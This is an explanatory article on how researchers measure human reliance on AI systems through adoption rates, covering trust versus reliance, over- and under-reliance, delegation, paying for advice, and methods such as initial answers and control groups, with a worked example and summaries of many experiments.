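# Measuring reliance on AI by whether people adopt its predictions

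## What adoption, reliance and trust mean

An adoption rate is the share of an AI system's predictions that people act on. Researchers who study how people make decisions with AI use it to measure reliance, the degree to which people let the system's output determine or change what they decide. The measure applies when an AI system predicts something about a case, such as whether a defendant will be re-arrested, whether a hotel review is fake, or what price a used car should sell for. A person sees the prediction, accepts or overrides it, and makes the final decision. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, call this pattern common and note that it is appealing as a way to retain human control. Raees and Papangelis (2026), who reviewed 22 papers on the subject in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, write that the person keeps the responsibility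 as well as the final say.

If people accept an AI's correct predictions and override its wrong ones, the two together can also make better decisions than either would alone, which researchers call complementarity. Often this doesn't happen. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. This can happen because people ignored good predictions or because they accepted bad ones, and counting acceptances and overrides is a natural first step towards finding out which.

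### Three terms

Adoption means acting on the AI's prediction. A person can do this by accepting a prediction already on the screen, by switching to it from a different answer, or by handing the decision to the system. An override is a final decision that differs from the prediction. Both are observable, so a computer can record them without anyone having to ask the person. For example, if the prediction and the final answer are both "yes", the computer can store a match.

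Reliance is the behaviour of letting the AI's output determine or change one's decision. A match between a person's answer and the AI's prediction does not establish that the prediction influenced the answer. For example, a radiologist might conclude that a scan shows no tumour, then see that the AI predicts the same. Her final answer matches the prediction, but she would have given it anyway. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that studies which treat reliance as a simple choice between accepting and rejecting cannot separate people who followed the AI from people who already agreed with it. Guo and colleagues leave the level of reliance undefined when the person and the AI make the same recommendation. Researchers therefore have to infer reliance from adoption, using some evidence of what the person would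 have decided without the prediction. The most direct evidence is an initial answer, which the person gives before seeing the prediction.

*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) describes reliance as directly observable, to contrast it with trust. The description works for that purpose, because a final answer can be recorded more directly than a feeling. But the paper also defines reliance as behaviour that follows from a system's advice, and a record of decisions shows only that a decision came after the advice, not that the advice influenced it.

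Trust is the attitude that a system will help when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. This definition comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. Some earlier writers had treated trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable or as the resulting behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, still ties trust to a willingness to accept vulnerability. To distinguish these usages, Lee and See borrowed a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances permit. In this framework, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour.

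Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own ability also affect reliance. Raees and Papangelis point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's questionnaire scores correlated only moderately with their tendency to follow the AI's advice.

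Scharowski and colleagues use two experiments to illustrate the practical consequences of confusing the terms. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people relied on the machine's prediction, and found that certain explanations raised it. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm for university admissions, measured trust with a survey scale, and found that explanations made no difference. The results don't necessarily conflict, even though both studies use the word "trust", because Lai and Tan measured what people did, while Cheng and colleagues measured their attitudes.

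### Origins in research on automation and advice

Concern about relying too much or too little on machines is older than modern AI. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms for how people deal with automation. "Use" meant an operator voluntarily switching automation on or off. "Misuse" meant overreliance, which can lead operators to monitor a machine badly or make biased decisions. "Disuse" meant neglecting or underusing automation. They attributed much of it to false alarms, because designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the hazard is, so most warnings are false and operators stop heeding them. "Abuse" meant designers or managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it.

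Lee and See gave examples of both misuse and disuse. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. In their example of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. In cases like these, relying on the machine means engaging it or leaving it engaged. Lee and See acknowledged that this was a simplification, because automation can have many modes and reliance is often a matter of degree.

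Research on automation supplied the two kinds of error and the distinction between trust and reliance, but the procedure for measuring reliance case by case came largely from psychology experiments on how people take advice from one another. In the usual set-up, which researchers credit to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, a "judge" must make the decision and an "advisor" offers an opinion on it.

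The first experiment in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) is a well-known example. Thirty undergraduates estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. In a second round, they saw each question again with their own earlier estimate and an advisor's, and gave a final estimate. A computer drew the advice at random from 50 estimates that other people had made in an earlier study. The students could use or ignore it, and they earned a bonus of one Israeli shekel (about 30 US cents at the time) for every final estimate that was more accurate than average.

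Yaniv then calculated the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the initial estimate to the advice that a person moves. The weight is 0 if the person keeps the initial estimate and 1 if they adopt the advice. The mean was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. In his sample question, the student first dates the Suez Canal to 1905, and the advisor dates it to 1830. A weight of 0.27 would move the student to about 1885, whereas averaging the two estimates would give 1867 or 1868, close to the true date of 1869. Across the experiments, advice made estimates more accurate, but people gained less from it than they could have.

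This research also showed that people take advice for more than one reason. In Harvey and Fischer (1997), *Taking advice*, judges took more advice from advisors with more experience than themselves, as expected if they wanted to be accurate. But experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which Harvey and Fischer interpret as a wish to share responsibility when an error would be serious. Someone who accepts an AI's prediction may likewise want to share responsibility as much as to be accurate, and a record of whether they accepted it doesn't distinguish between these motives.

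According to Ibrahim and colleagues, studies that put an AI system in the advisor's place became common around 2020. Most of them used systems that choose one label from a fixed set, such as "genuine" or "deceptive", so the judge's response could easily be treated as accepting or rejecting that label. This scheme fits chatbots built on large language models less well, because their answers can be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, and a long conversation may have no single moment when the user accepts or rejects anything.

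### Why researchers use the measure

Measuring adoption appeals to researchers in large part because the experiments are easy to run. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 articles from psychology and management, about four-fifths of which reported laboratory experiments. In the typical experiment, participants work alone, receive the opinion of an anonymous stranger and decide within minutes. Replacing the stranger with an AI makes the procedure no harder. In 7 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the researchers simulated the predictions, so they did not need a working AI system.

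One drawback of this low-cost approach is that 20 of those 22 papers tested lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. About half acknowledged this as a limitation. How readily a crowd worker accepts a prediction about a medical scan is weak evidence of how readily a radiologist would accept it.

Adoption also has the advantage of being behavior rather than self-report, which is what a questionnaire collects. Scharowski and colleagues note that people may say they trust a system and then behave as though they do not. A count of accepted predictions does not depend on how well people know their own minds or on what they think the experimenter wants to hear.

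Finally, experimenters can attach money to the decisions. Yaniv's students had a reason to weigh advice carefully, because their bonuses could add up to more than the flat fee of 12 shekels that some of them received for taking part. Payment also lets researchers express a mistaken acceptance or override as a loss of earnings. Guo and colleagues favour this way of scoring because some mistakes cost far more than others. However, the sums are usually small, and Kämmer and colleagues observe that participants seldom face consequences beyond a payment at the end of the session.

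### Appropriate reliance

A high adoption rate is not good in itself. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with the help of an AI that combined two assessments, one of the photographs and one of the technical specifications. Participants followed the AI more when they could see that the two assessments agreed. But agreement gave no sign of which predictions were correct, because the researchers had chosen the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether its assessments agreed or not.

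Researchers usually want appropriate reliance, which means that people follow the AI when that is the better choice and not otherwise. Under the most common definition, people should agree with each AI recommendation that is correct and disagree with each one that is incorrect. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes this definition but notes that the literature has not settled on one. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues also found no common definition in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). They proposed their own, which Raees and Papangelis report as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. The two definitions can give different results. A person who accepts everything from an AI that happens to be right throughout a test meets the first definition without showing the ability that the second requires.

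The case-by-case version defines two kinds of error. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong prediction, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. In an example from Ibrahim and colleagues, a programmer over-relies by accepting AI-generated code that contains a security hole. A doctor who dismisses an accurate warning under-relies. Both labels depend on the ground truth, the correct answer researchers use to score the person and the AI, which the person usually doesn't have at the time. Someone who follows a system with an excellent record, on a case with no visible sign of trouble, still over-relies by this definition if the prediction is wrong. Partly for this reason, researchers disagree on how to score appropriate reliance, and some define over- and under-reliance by a person's overall level of reliance instead.

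### A worked example

In this invented example, a person makes 100 yes-or-no decisions alone, then makes each one again after seeing an AI's prediction for it.

| Before the person sees the prediction | Decisions | What the person does after seeing it | Correct at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 56 | Keeps the answer in all 56 | 56 | 0 |
| Only the person right | 14 | Switches to the AI's answer in 7, keeps own answer in 7 | 7 | 7 |
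| Only the AI right | 24 | Switches to the AI's answer in 15, keeps own answer in 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 6 | Keeps the answer in all 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | Switches in 22, keeps the answer in 78 | 78 | 22 |

Alone, the person is right in 56 + 14 = 70 of the 100 decisions and the AI in 56 + 24 = 80, so their accuracies are 70% and 80%. Each decision has only two possible answers, so when both are wrong, they have given the same answer. They therefore agree at the start in 56 + 6 = 62 decisions and disagree in the other 38. The prediction can change the person's answer to the AI's only in those 38.

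The person switches in 22 of them. Fifteen of the switches correct a mistake and 7 introduce one, so the person makes 8 more correct decisions and their accuracy rises from 70% to 78%. If the experimenter paid one dollar for each correct final decision, the person would earn $8 more than by working alone and $2 less than by accepting every prediction.

Judged case by case, the 9 decisions in which the person keeps a wrong answer against a correct prediction are under-reliance, and the 7 in which the person abandons a right answer for a wrong prediction are over-reliance. The 6 in which the person and the AI were both wrong from the start are harder to classify. The older of the scoring schemes that Raees and Papangelis compare counts them as over-reliance because the person's final answer matches a wrong prediction. The scheme of Schemmer and colleagues leaves them out because the person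 had already reached the wrong answer without the AI's help.

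## Choosing which act counts as adoption

Researchers have to decide which act to count before they can compute an adoption rate. In the worked example, a researcher who counts every final answer that matches the AI's prediction finds 62 + 22 = 84 adoptions, and one who counts only switches finds 22. Other studies count acts that require more commitment, such as letting the system decide before its answer is visible, paying for its advice, or choosing to use the tool at all. People who readily do one of these are often reluctant to do another, so two studies can both report "adoption" but measure different behaviors.

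### Taking one prediction

Accepting a single prediction that is already on the screen is the smallest commitment, and the person can still reject the next one. Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, built a game around this act and added delegation and payment later in the game.

The players were crowd workers who each ran a lemonade stand for 14 simulated days. Each day a player saw the price of lemons and a weather forecast that was right 80% of the time, then decided how many cups to make, from 1 to 10. A cup cost about half a coin to make and sold for one coin, and a coin was worth two US cents. Demand depended on the actual weather, ranging from at most 2 cups on a rainy day to between 8 and 10 on a sunny one. Unsold cups did not carry over to the next day.

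From day 3, players entered a number of cups and then saw the number an advisor recommended. They could keep their own number or press a "Take Advice" button to replace it. Ben David and colleagues called the share of players who took the advice on a given day "readiness to adopt". They excluded 65 of the 514 respondents for finishing in less than six minutes, too fast for anyone paying attention, and analysed the other 449.

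For the first four days of advice, the recommendation equalled that day's upcoming demand. On day 7 the researchers made the advisor fail by showing every player a sunny forecast and a recommendation to make 10 cups, then setting demand to zero. After that, its recommendations were accurate again. On day 11 players gained an autopilot, a "Decide for me" option that set the number of cups without showing it to them first. On the last day, the researchers announced that advice would no longer be free and asked players what they would pay for it.

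| Day | Situation | Readiness to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | First day of advice | 60% |
| 7 | After four perfect recommendations, before the failure | 85.5% |
| 8 | Day after the failure | 61% |
| 10 | Two days later | 66% |
| 11 | Autopilot becomes available | 94% |
| Last | Advice is to cost money | 77% |

Counting single acceptances shows how people respond to a system's recent performance. In a lemonade-stand game run by Ben David and colleagues, one bad recommendation erased nearly all the gain in acceptance from four perfect ones. Counting single acceptances also lets researchers compare ways of presenting the same advice. The researchers randomly assigned each player to one of five labels, which attributed the recommendation to a human expert, an algorithm without explanation, or an algorithm with one of three explanations. The simplest explanation was only that the algorithm used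 several years of data from lemonade stands. Another added the player's own sales and market demand, and another added that the algorithm was 90 percent certain.

On day 3, 73% of players who saw the certainty figure took the advice, against an average of 57% for the other explanations. This advantage did not last through the run of perfect advice. After the failure, adoption fell by 41% among players who had seen no explanation, 21% among those shown the certainty figure, and 16% among those shown which data the algorithm used. These differences only just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers made many comparisons, so the evidence is suggestive at best. At the start, 56% of players took the human's advice and 58% took the unexplained algorithm's, but by day 7 the algorithm's adoption rate was 16 percentage points higher.

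Even in this simple design, a player who did not press the button had not necessarily disagreed with the recommendation, because one who had already chosen the recommended number got the same result either way. Counting single acceptances suits cases where the prediction is a label, people see every prediction, and the researcher wants to follow their reactions over time.

### Moving a number towards the prediction

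A player who planned to make 4 cups and saw a recommendation of 10 might have preferred 7, but the game allowed only 4 or 10. When the prediction is a number, researchers can instead capture partial influence by recording how far the person moves towards it, as Yaniv did with the weight of advice.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which people made numerical estimates about an image and forecast the popularity of songs and romantic attraction. Lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. But this preference weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than between the algorithm's and another advisor's. People may therefore be willing to blend an algorithm's estimate into their own but reluctant to replace their own with it. If so, a study that permits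 blending will find more influence than one that forces a choice.

A person can move towards an AI's prediction without changing their decision. Suppose a bank refuses any loan with more than a 10% risk of default. A loan officer first estimates the risk at 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 5%, and settles on 12%. She has moved more than half of the way to the AI's estimate, but the applicant still gets no loan. Movement is a good measure for forecasts and valuations, where each step towards the advice has some effect. Where a cut-off turns the estimate into a decision, researchers should record the decision as well.

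### Letting the system decide unseen

People who delegate a decision to an AI commit to its prediction before they see it, so they cannot be accepting it merely because they agree with it. The scoring schemes that Raees and Papangelis compare all assume that the person makes the final decision, so a study of delegation needs its own way to count adoption.

Delegation partly reflects how accurate people expect the system to be. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who believed more strongly that the AI would be correct were more likely to delegate decisions to it. The link was weaker in a perceptual task, probably because participants already delegated so often that the rate had little room to rise.

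But delegation also saves work, which makes the jump from 66% to 94% in the lemonade game hard to interpret. Confidence was recovering slowly before the autopilot became available, by 5 percentage points in two days. At that pace, adoption would have reached 68% or 69% on day 11, leaving about 25 of the 28 points unexplained. Even if confidence had returned overnight to its earlier peak of 85.5%, 8.5 points would remain. Convenience is a likely explanation for much of the rest, since players on autopilot no longer had to work out a number. Ben David and colleagues also attribute the jump to people's wish to avoid effort and pass on responsibility, and they note that only a few dollars were at stake.

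Part of the jump may come from how adoption was counted. The 94% combines players who used the autopilot with players who took advice by hand. Some autopilot users would have picked the recommended number themselves, as they could on earlier days. The effects of confidence and convenience can't be separated exactly, because every player got the autopilot on the same day. Giving it to a random half of the players, and reporting automatic and manual adoption separately, would have separated the two effects much more closely.

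In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), pairs of participants acted as rival firms that set prices over many rounds. Of the 300 participants, 200 had access to an algorithm that had learned to keep prices high by playing against other algorithms. Half of these 200 could let it set all their prices for a whole game. The other half could sign up for recommended prices and override any of them. Those who delegated still had to click through every round, so delegating saved them no time.

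In the pricing game, 53% on average chose to delegate and 82% signed up for recommendations. This is the opposite of the lemonade result, where adoption rose once people could delegate. The contrast fits the idea that convenience drove much of that rise but doesn't prove it, because the pricing game also committed people to the algorithm for longer and had them compete against a rival.

Signing up for recommendations was a weak commitment. When the algorithm recommended the high price, participants who had signed up followed it between 50% and 79% of the time, depending on the game. The market price was always 4, the most profitable level, when both firms delegated, but averaged around 2.5 when both had only signed up for recommendations. The 82% figure therefore greatly overstates how far the algorithm determined prices.

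*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of delegation with acceptance, because the same 243 people had access to both. They bargained in groups of three over coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played three games in random order, each with a different form of help from the same language model. An "advisor" suggested a move, which the player could send or edit. A "coach" commented on a move that the player had drafted. A "delegate" moved on the player's behalf, and the player could not veto the move. On every turn, players could also choose to act without the AI.

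When making offers, players used the advisor and the delegate at similar rates, 54.9% and 48.5%. But players who consulted the advisor sent its offer unchanged in 70.6% of cases, so only about 39% of all offers in the advisor games were the AI's own. If adoption counts only offers sent unchanged, the AI determined more offers when people delegated than when they took advice. When players were asked which form of help they would want in future, 44% chose the advisor and only 19% the delegate, a far wider gap than the one in their behaviour.

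Players may also have chosen the delegate partly because it was convenient. They had 60 seconds per turn, and the model took more than 10 seconds to respond, which left less time to read and edit the advisor's suggestions.

People don't always delegate to an AI they know is accurate, either. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. For every decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, some of them very poor. In one condition, 30 participants could see for certain which system was right 90% of the time. They delegated only 57.7% of their decisions and earned less as a result.

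The same experiment shows why researchers should record which systems people delegate to as well as how often they delegate. Showing participants an accuracy score for each system did not significantly change the delegation rate. But when three of the ten systems were poor, showing the scores cut the share of delegated decisions that went to a poor system from 32% to 5.5%.

A choice between delegating and refusing also leaves out people who would use the system and check its work. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) offered that option to 56 engineering students, who judged an AI's answers about seven short videos. After each video, the students indicated whether they would have the AI summarise a similar one. They chose to delegate fully in 12% of cases, to use the AI but check its work in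 59%, and to reject it in 29%. The adoption rate is therefore 12% if only full delegation counts and 71% if any use does. These were intentions about a future task, and people who plan to check an AI's work may not do so.

Delegation is the right act to count when the finished system will work without a person reviewing each case. The experimenter should make delegating take about as long as deciding the case oneself, unless the study is partly about saved effort.

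### Paying for the advice

People may take advice just because it is free. Charging for it discourages this, and the amount people offer to pay measures how much they value the advice.

In the lemonade game, 77% of players still wanted advice when it would cost money, down from the peak under autopilot. Players could name their own price, so a high price did not deter the others. Players who had seen an algorithm with an explanation offered 1.77 coins on average, about a cent and a half more than the 1.01 coins offered by those who had seen no explanation.

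The share of people willing to pay for advice and the average amount they offer can also rank advisers differently. Fewer players wanted paid advice from the human expert than from the unexplained algorithm, 63% against 79%, yet the average offer for the human was higher. Although the difference in offers was weak and disappeared when the researchers controlled for age, gender and questionnaire scores, it is still a reason to report both figures.

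The prices people say they would pay for advice can easily differ from what it is worth to them. The lemonade players named theirs on the last day of the game, when little advice was left to buy. A standard safeguard is to draw a price at random and sell the advice at that price to everyone who offered at least as much. People then gain nothing by understating its value to them and risk overpaying if they overstate it.

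Payment works best as a measure of adoption for products that people buy for themselves, such as financial advice. In a hospital or law firm, the employer usually pays, so a doctor's or lawyer's willingness to pay for a system is a poor measure of whether they will follow it. Willingness to pay also depends on how much money people have.

### Choosing to use the tool at all

Except for the sign-up rates, all the rates so far describe people who already have the system in front of them. Outside the laboratory, many people never open it. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) define adoption as a decision-maker's voluntary and consistent use of a tool. They distinguish it from an organisation's decision to buy the tool, and from reliance, which can begin only after someone chooses to consult the tool.

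Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 people from medicine, law, journalism and the public sector, both practitioners and researchers who work closely with them. They sorted the reasons for using or avoiding AI into four groups: the person's professional background, their view of the system, the consequences for themselves, and the consequences for others, such as patients or employers. Many of these reasons have little to do with whether a given prediction is right. One participant from medicine objected to using an algorithm to direct doctors while the doctors kept the liability. Lawyers worried about exposing confidential client information, and several participants complained that AI tools fitted badly into their existing work.

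The same kind of tool can be common in one profession and rare in another. Participants said AI that searches and organises documents is useful in journalism, law and the public sector, but the medical participants said clinicians seldom use it to review patient histories. The interviews included only two participants from law and six from medicine, so they can show reasons why people don't use a tool, but not how common each reason is.

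The rate at which people accept advice has a selection problem because it describes only those who use the tool, and they may differ from those who don't. Suppose the person in the worked example belongs to an office of ten people who each make 100 decisions, and only four of them use the AI. If all four respond to it as that person does, the AI changes 22% of its users' decisions but only about 9% of decisions across the office.

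Selection can also raise the rate without anyone becoming more willing to accept predictions. Suppose ten users see the same number of predictions, and five of them accept 80% while the other five accept 20%. The overall rate is 50%. If the five who accept fewer predictions stop using the tool, the rate rises to 80%, and a manager who sees only the overall rate might conclude that users have become more willing to accept predictions.

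Laboratory studies can have the same problem when use is voluntary. In the bargaining games, between 28% and 38% of players, depending on the form of help, never used the AI to make an offer. Players who never used the delegate gained slightly more on average than those who did. Zhu and colleagues warn against concluding that the AI's presence caused all of the non-users' success, because skilled bargainers may have preferred to play without its help. To estimate the effect of access, they compared all players offered the AI, including those who ignored it, with groups that had no AI.

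An adoption study can apply the same principle by reporting how many people had access to the tool, how many used it, and how often those users accepted its predictions. Experimenters who want to observe non-use have to let participants decline the tool. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, participants choosing an AI advisor for new tasks could also choose none, so the researchers could distinguish which advisor people preferred from whether they were willing to use one at all.

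## Finding out what the person would have decided without the AI

A person's final decision may match the AI's prediction without having been influenced by it. In the worked example, the person had already reached 62 of the 84 matching answers before seeing the AI's predictions, so they would have given those 62 answers without the AI.

The overlap is large because the person and the AI are both usually right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). With accuracies of 70% and 80%, as in the worked example, this comes to 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. If both are right 90% of the time, they agree in 82% of cases even when the AI has no influence on the person. They agree even more often if they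 tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

Overlap can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose novices are right 60% of the time, experts are right 90% of the time, and both groups ignore an AI that is right 80% of the time. The novices will match 56% of its predictions and the experts 74%. A researcher who treated every match as adoption would wrongly conclude that the experts relied on the AI more.

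Real studies have a similar amount of overlap between people's decisions and the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. On average, people and the AI disagreed in only about a third of cases.

People may make the decision the AI predicts even without seeing its prediction. To account for this, researchers can ask people for an initial answer before showing them the AI's prediction, compare people who get advice with people who don't, or randomise what the AI recommends.

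### Recording an initial answer

In a sequential design, people answer, see the prediction, and may then revise their answer. In a concurrent design, they see the prediction from the start, so researchers see only the final answer. The worked example is sequential, so researchers can separate the 62 answers that already matched the prediction from the 22 that people switched to match it.

The time between the answer people give without the AI and the one they give with it varies by study. Groh and colleagues asked people how likely a video was to be a deepfake, showed them a model's estimate, and let them adjust their own estimate straight away. Reverberi and colleagues had 21 endoscopists diagnose lesions in 504 video clips, then diagnose the same lesions with AI advice at least two weeks later. A long gap makes it harder for people to remember their first answers and stick to them out of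 consistency, but it also gives them more time to change their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI.

After collecting initial answers, researchers must still decide how to treat confirmations, the cases where the person already agreed with the AI. An experiment on overprescribing shows how much that decision matters. Wang, Wei and Xue (2024), in *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, gave 120 medical students 20 exam questions each. Every question described a patient and listed five medicines. Only one was correct, but students could choose up to two. After answering, they saw a recommendation and explanation from ChatGPT, which was right on about 74% of such questions, and then answered again.

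The researchers divided the students equally among three pay schemes. The "Flat" scheme paid 3 yuan per question whatever the student chose. The "Progressive" scheme paid 2 yuan for choosing one medicine and 4 yuan for choosing two, whether or not they were correct. The "Regressive" scheme paid the most for choosing only the correct medicine and nothing for choosing two wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues' main measure of adoption includes confirmations, while their adjusted measure includes only changes toward the AI's advice.

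| First answer | Second answer | Share of decisions | Main measure | Adjusted measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the AI's medicine | No change towards the AI's advice | 48.5% | Adoption | No adoption |
| Includes the AI's medicine and another | Only the AI's medicine | 13.8% | Adoption | Adoption |
| Leaves out the AI's medicine | Includes it | 34.3% | Adoption | Adoption |
| Leaves out the AI's medicine | Still leaves it out | 3.5% | No adoption | No adoption |

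The adoption rate is about 97% on the main measure and 48% on the adjusted one. The Progressive pay scheme has the highest rate on the main measure (97.6%, against 95.3% for Flat and 96.8% for Regressive) but the lowest on the adjusted one (47.3%, against 48.9% for Flat and 48.1% for Regressive).

The Progressive scheme paid students to choose two medicines. Before seeing any advice, they chose two on 58% of questions, compared with 24% under the Flat scheme and 26% under the Regressive one. Choosing two gave them two chances to include the one the AI would recommend, so Wang and colleagues attribute the scheme's higher adoption rate on the main measure to confirmations, where the AI recommended a medicine the student had already chosen.

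They report that the difference between the schemes disappears on the adjusted measure, but their regressions show only that it is no longer statistically significant. After they controlled for the students' characteristics, the Progressive scheme raised adoption by a statistically significant 3.2 percentage points over Flat on the main measure. On the adjusted measure the estimate was larger, at 4.6 points, but not significant because its standard error had grown from 1.1 points to 3.9. An estimate this imprecise is compatible with no effect and with an effect of about 12 points, so removing the confirmations did not show that the schemes led to equal adoption.

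The choice of measure also changes which students appear to adopt the advice. On the main measure, students' self-reported trust in AI made almost no difference, and their ability, measured by a ten-question practice test, had no significant association with adoption. On the adjusted measure, each extra point on the trust scale went with 8.6 percentage points more adoption, a significant association, while each additional correct answer on the practice test went with nearly 5 percentage points less.

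The finding about ability may be partly an artifact of the adjusted measure, which still divides by all decisions, including those where the student already agreed with the AI. Suppose two students each switch to the AI's answer in half of their disagreements with it. The weaker student disagrees on 12 of the 20 questions and switches on 6, for an adoption rate of 30%. The stronger student disagrees on 6 and switches on 3, for a rate of 15%. The stronger student seems half as willing to follow the AI, although both are equally likely to switch when they disagree with it.

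Dividing only by the disagreements avoids this. The students' first answers left out the AI's medicine in 37.8% of decisions, and in 91% of those the second answer included it. Some students replaced their own choice and others added the AI's medicine to it. The same experiment can yield an adoption rate of 97%, 48% or 91%. In the worked example, the corresponding figure, which researchers call the switch fraction, is 22 switches out of 38 disagreements, or 58%.

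### What it costs to ask first

Asking for an initial answer may change how people respond to the prediction. They may want to defend their answer, or may adjust it too little because of anchoring, the tendency for a starting value to pull later judgments towards it. A prediction can also be an anchor. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton asked lay people to predict whether offenders would be re-arrested. They showed some participants a statistical tool's prediction first, which they called the anchoring condition, and had the others answer before seeing it. Because either order can affect people's final answers, researchers should use the one closest to how people will use the finished system.

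The medical students nearly always included the AI's medicine after first leaving it out, so people don't always stick to an answer they have recorded. But this is a weak test of anchoring, because the students could often add the AI's choice without giving up their own, while someone who has to say "cancer" or "no cancer" can only adopt a different answer by dropping their first one.

People may also put little effort into the first answer if they know help is coming. Careless first answers make the AI look more influential than it is, because people would have tried harder if working alone. Wang and colleagues addressed this by having a computer randomly choose which set of answers to pay for, the first or the second. This gave students under the Regressive scheme, where pay depended on being right, a reason to take both seriously.

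Some people would have changed their answer without any advice. When there are only two options, anyone who changes an answer after disagreeing with the AI ends up agreeing with it. If the person in the worked example would have reversed 4 of those 38 answers just by looking again, the AI was responsible for only 18 of the 22 switches. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by having some participants answer twice without advice. They can also estimate it by repeating a few cases within one session. In a skin cancer study by Chanda and colleagues, one of the 15 lesions each clinician diagnosed in the first phase was a repeat.

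People also have to give their first answer without the kind of AI help being studied. In the first session of the endoscopy experiment, the AI marked each lesion with a green box but gave no diagnosis. Comparing the two sessions can therefore show what the AI's diagnosis added, but not how doctors would have performed without any AI.

Outside experiments, people rarely record an answer before seeing the AI's. A radiologist who has to enter a diagnosis before opening the AI's result spends extra time on every scan, and a hospital may have little reason to keep paying for that time after a study ends. With some tools, there is no time to ask for an initial answer. For example, a code editor may suggest the rest of a line while the programmer is still deciding what to write.

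### Comparing people with and without advice

Researchers can estimate how often people would have matched the AI anyway by having a control group make the same decisions without advice. Nobody has to answer before seeing the advice, so this method works with a concurrent design. Researchers should assign people to the two groups at random, because otherwise a difference in skill between the groups could look like an effect of the advice.

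In four of the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues used, separate groups of people had made the decisions with and without advice. To infer how often people accepted a prediction, they first took the share of the control group that disagreed with it, which is the room for change. They then divided the actual change between the groups by this room:

acceptance rate for a case = (agreement with advice − agreement without advice) ÷ (1 − agreement without advice)

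Suppose an AI predicts that a hotel review is fake. Without advice, 40% of people call it fake, and with advice, 70% do. That share could have risen by 60 percentage points and rose by 30, so the acceptance rate is 50%. For the totals in the worked example, the formula gives (0.84 − 0.62) ÷ 0.38, or 58%, the same rate that the initial answers gave.

The formula gives the correct rate of acceptance only if nobody who would have chosen the AI's answer on their own rejects it after seeing it. Berger and colleagues make this assumption in their model of advice-taking. If it is wrong, people who switch away from the AI's answer cancel out some of those who switch to it. A rise of 30 percentage points in agreement with the AI might mean that 30 people in every 100 switched to its answer, or that 35 switched to it and 5 switched away.

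If everyone in the control group already agrees with the AI, advice can't increase agreement and the formula would divide by zero. Berger and colleagues set the acceptance rate to zero in these cases. They also set it to zero when people with advice agreed with the AI less often than people without it, because they took this as a sign of rejection. They then averaged the rates across cases, separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

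These two rules bias the average in opposite directions. Counting a case with no room for change as zero pulls the average down, even though the case contains no evidence about acceptance. If the acceptance rate is 50% in four cases and a fifth has no room for change, the average is 40% with the fifth counted as zero and 50% without it. Replacing negative rates with zero pushes the average up. Suppose advice has no effect, but chance differences between the groups produce a rate of 20% in half the cases and −20% in the other half. The average should be zero, but replacing the negative rates with zero raises it to 10%.

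Both problems are worse when few people judge each case. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, one of the four datasets, about five people judged each review in each condition. If 62% of people would agree with the AI about a review, all five people in a control group will agree with it about 9% of the time, and the review will have an acceptance rate of zero. One person can also change the acceptance rate a lot. If three of the five agree without advice and four of the five agree with it, the formula gives a rate of 50%.

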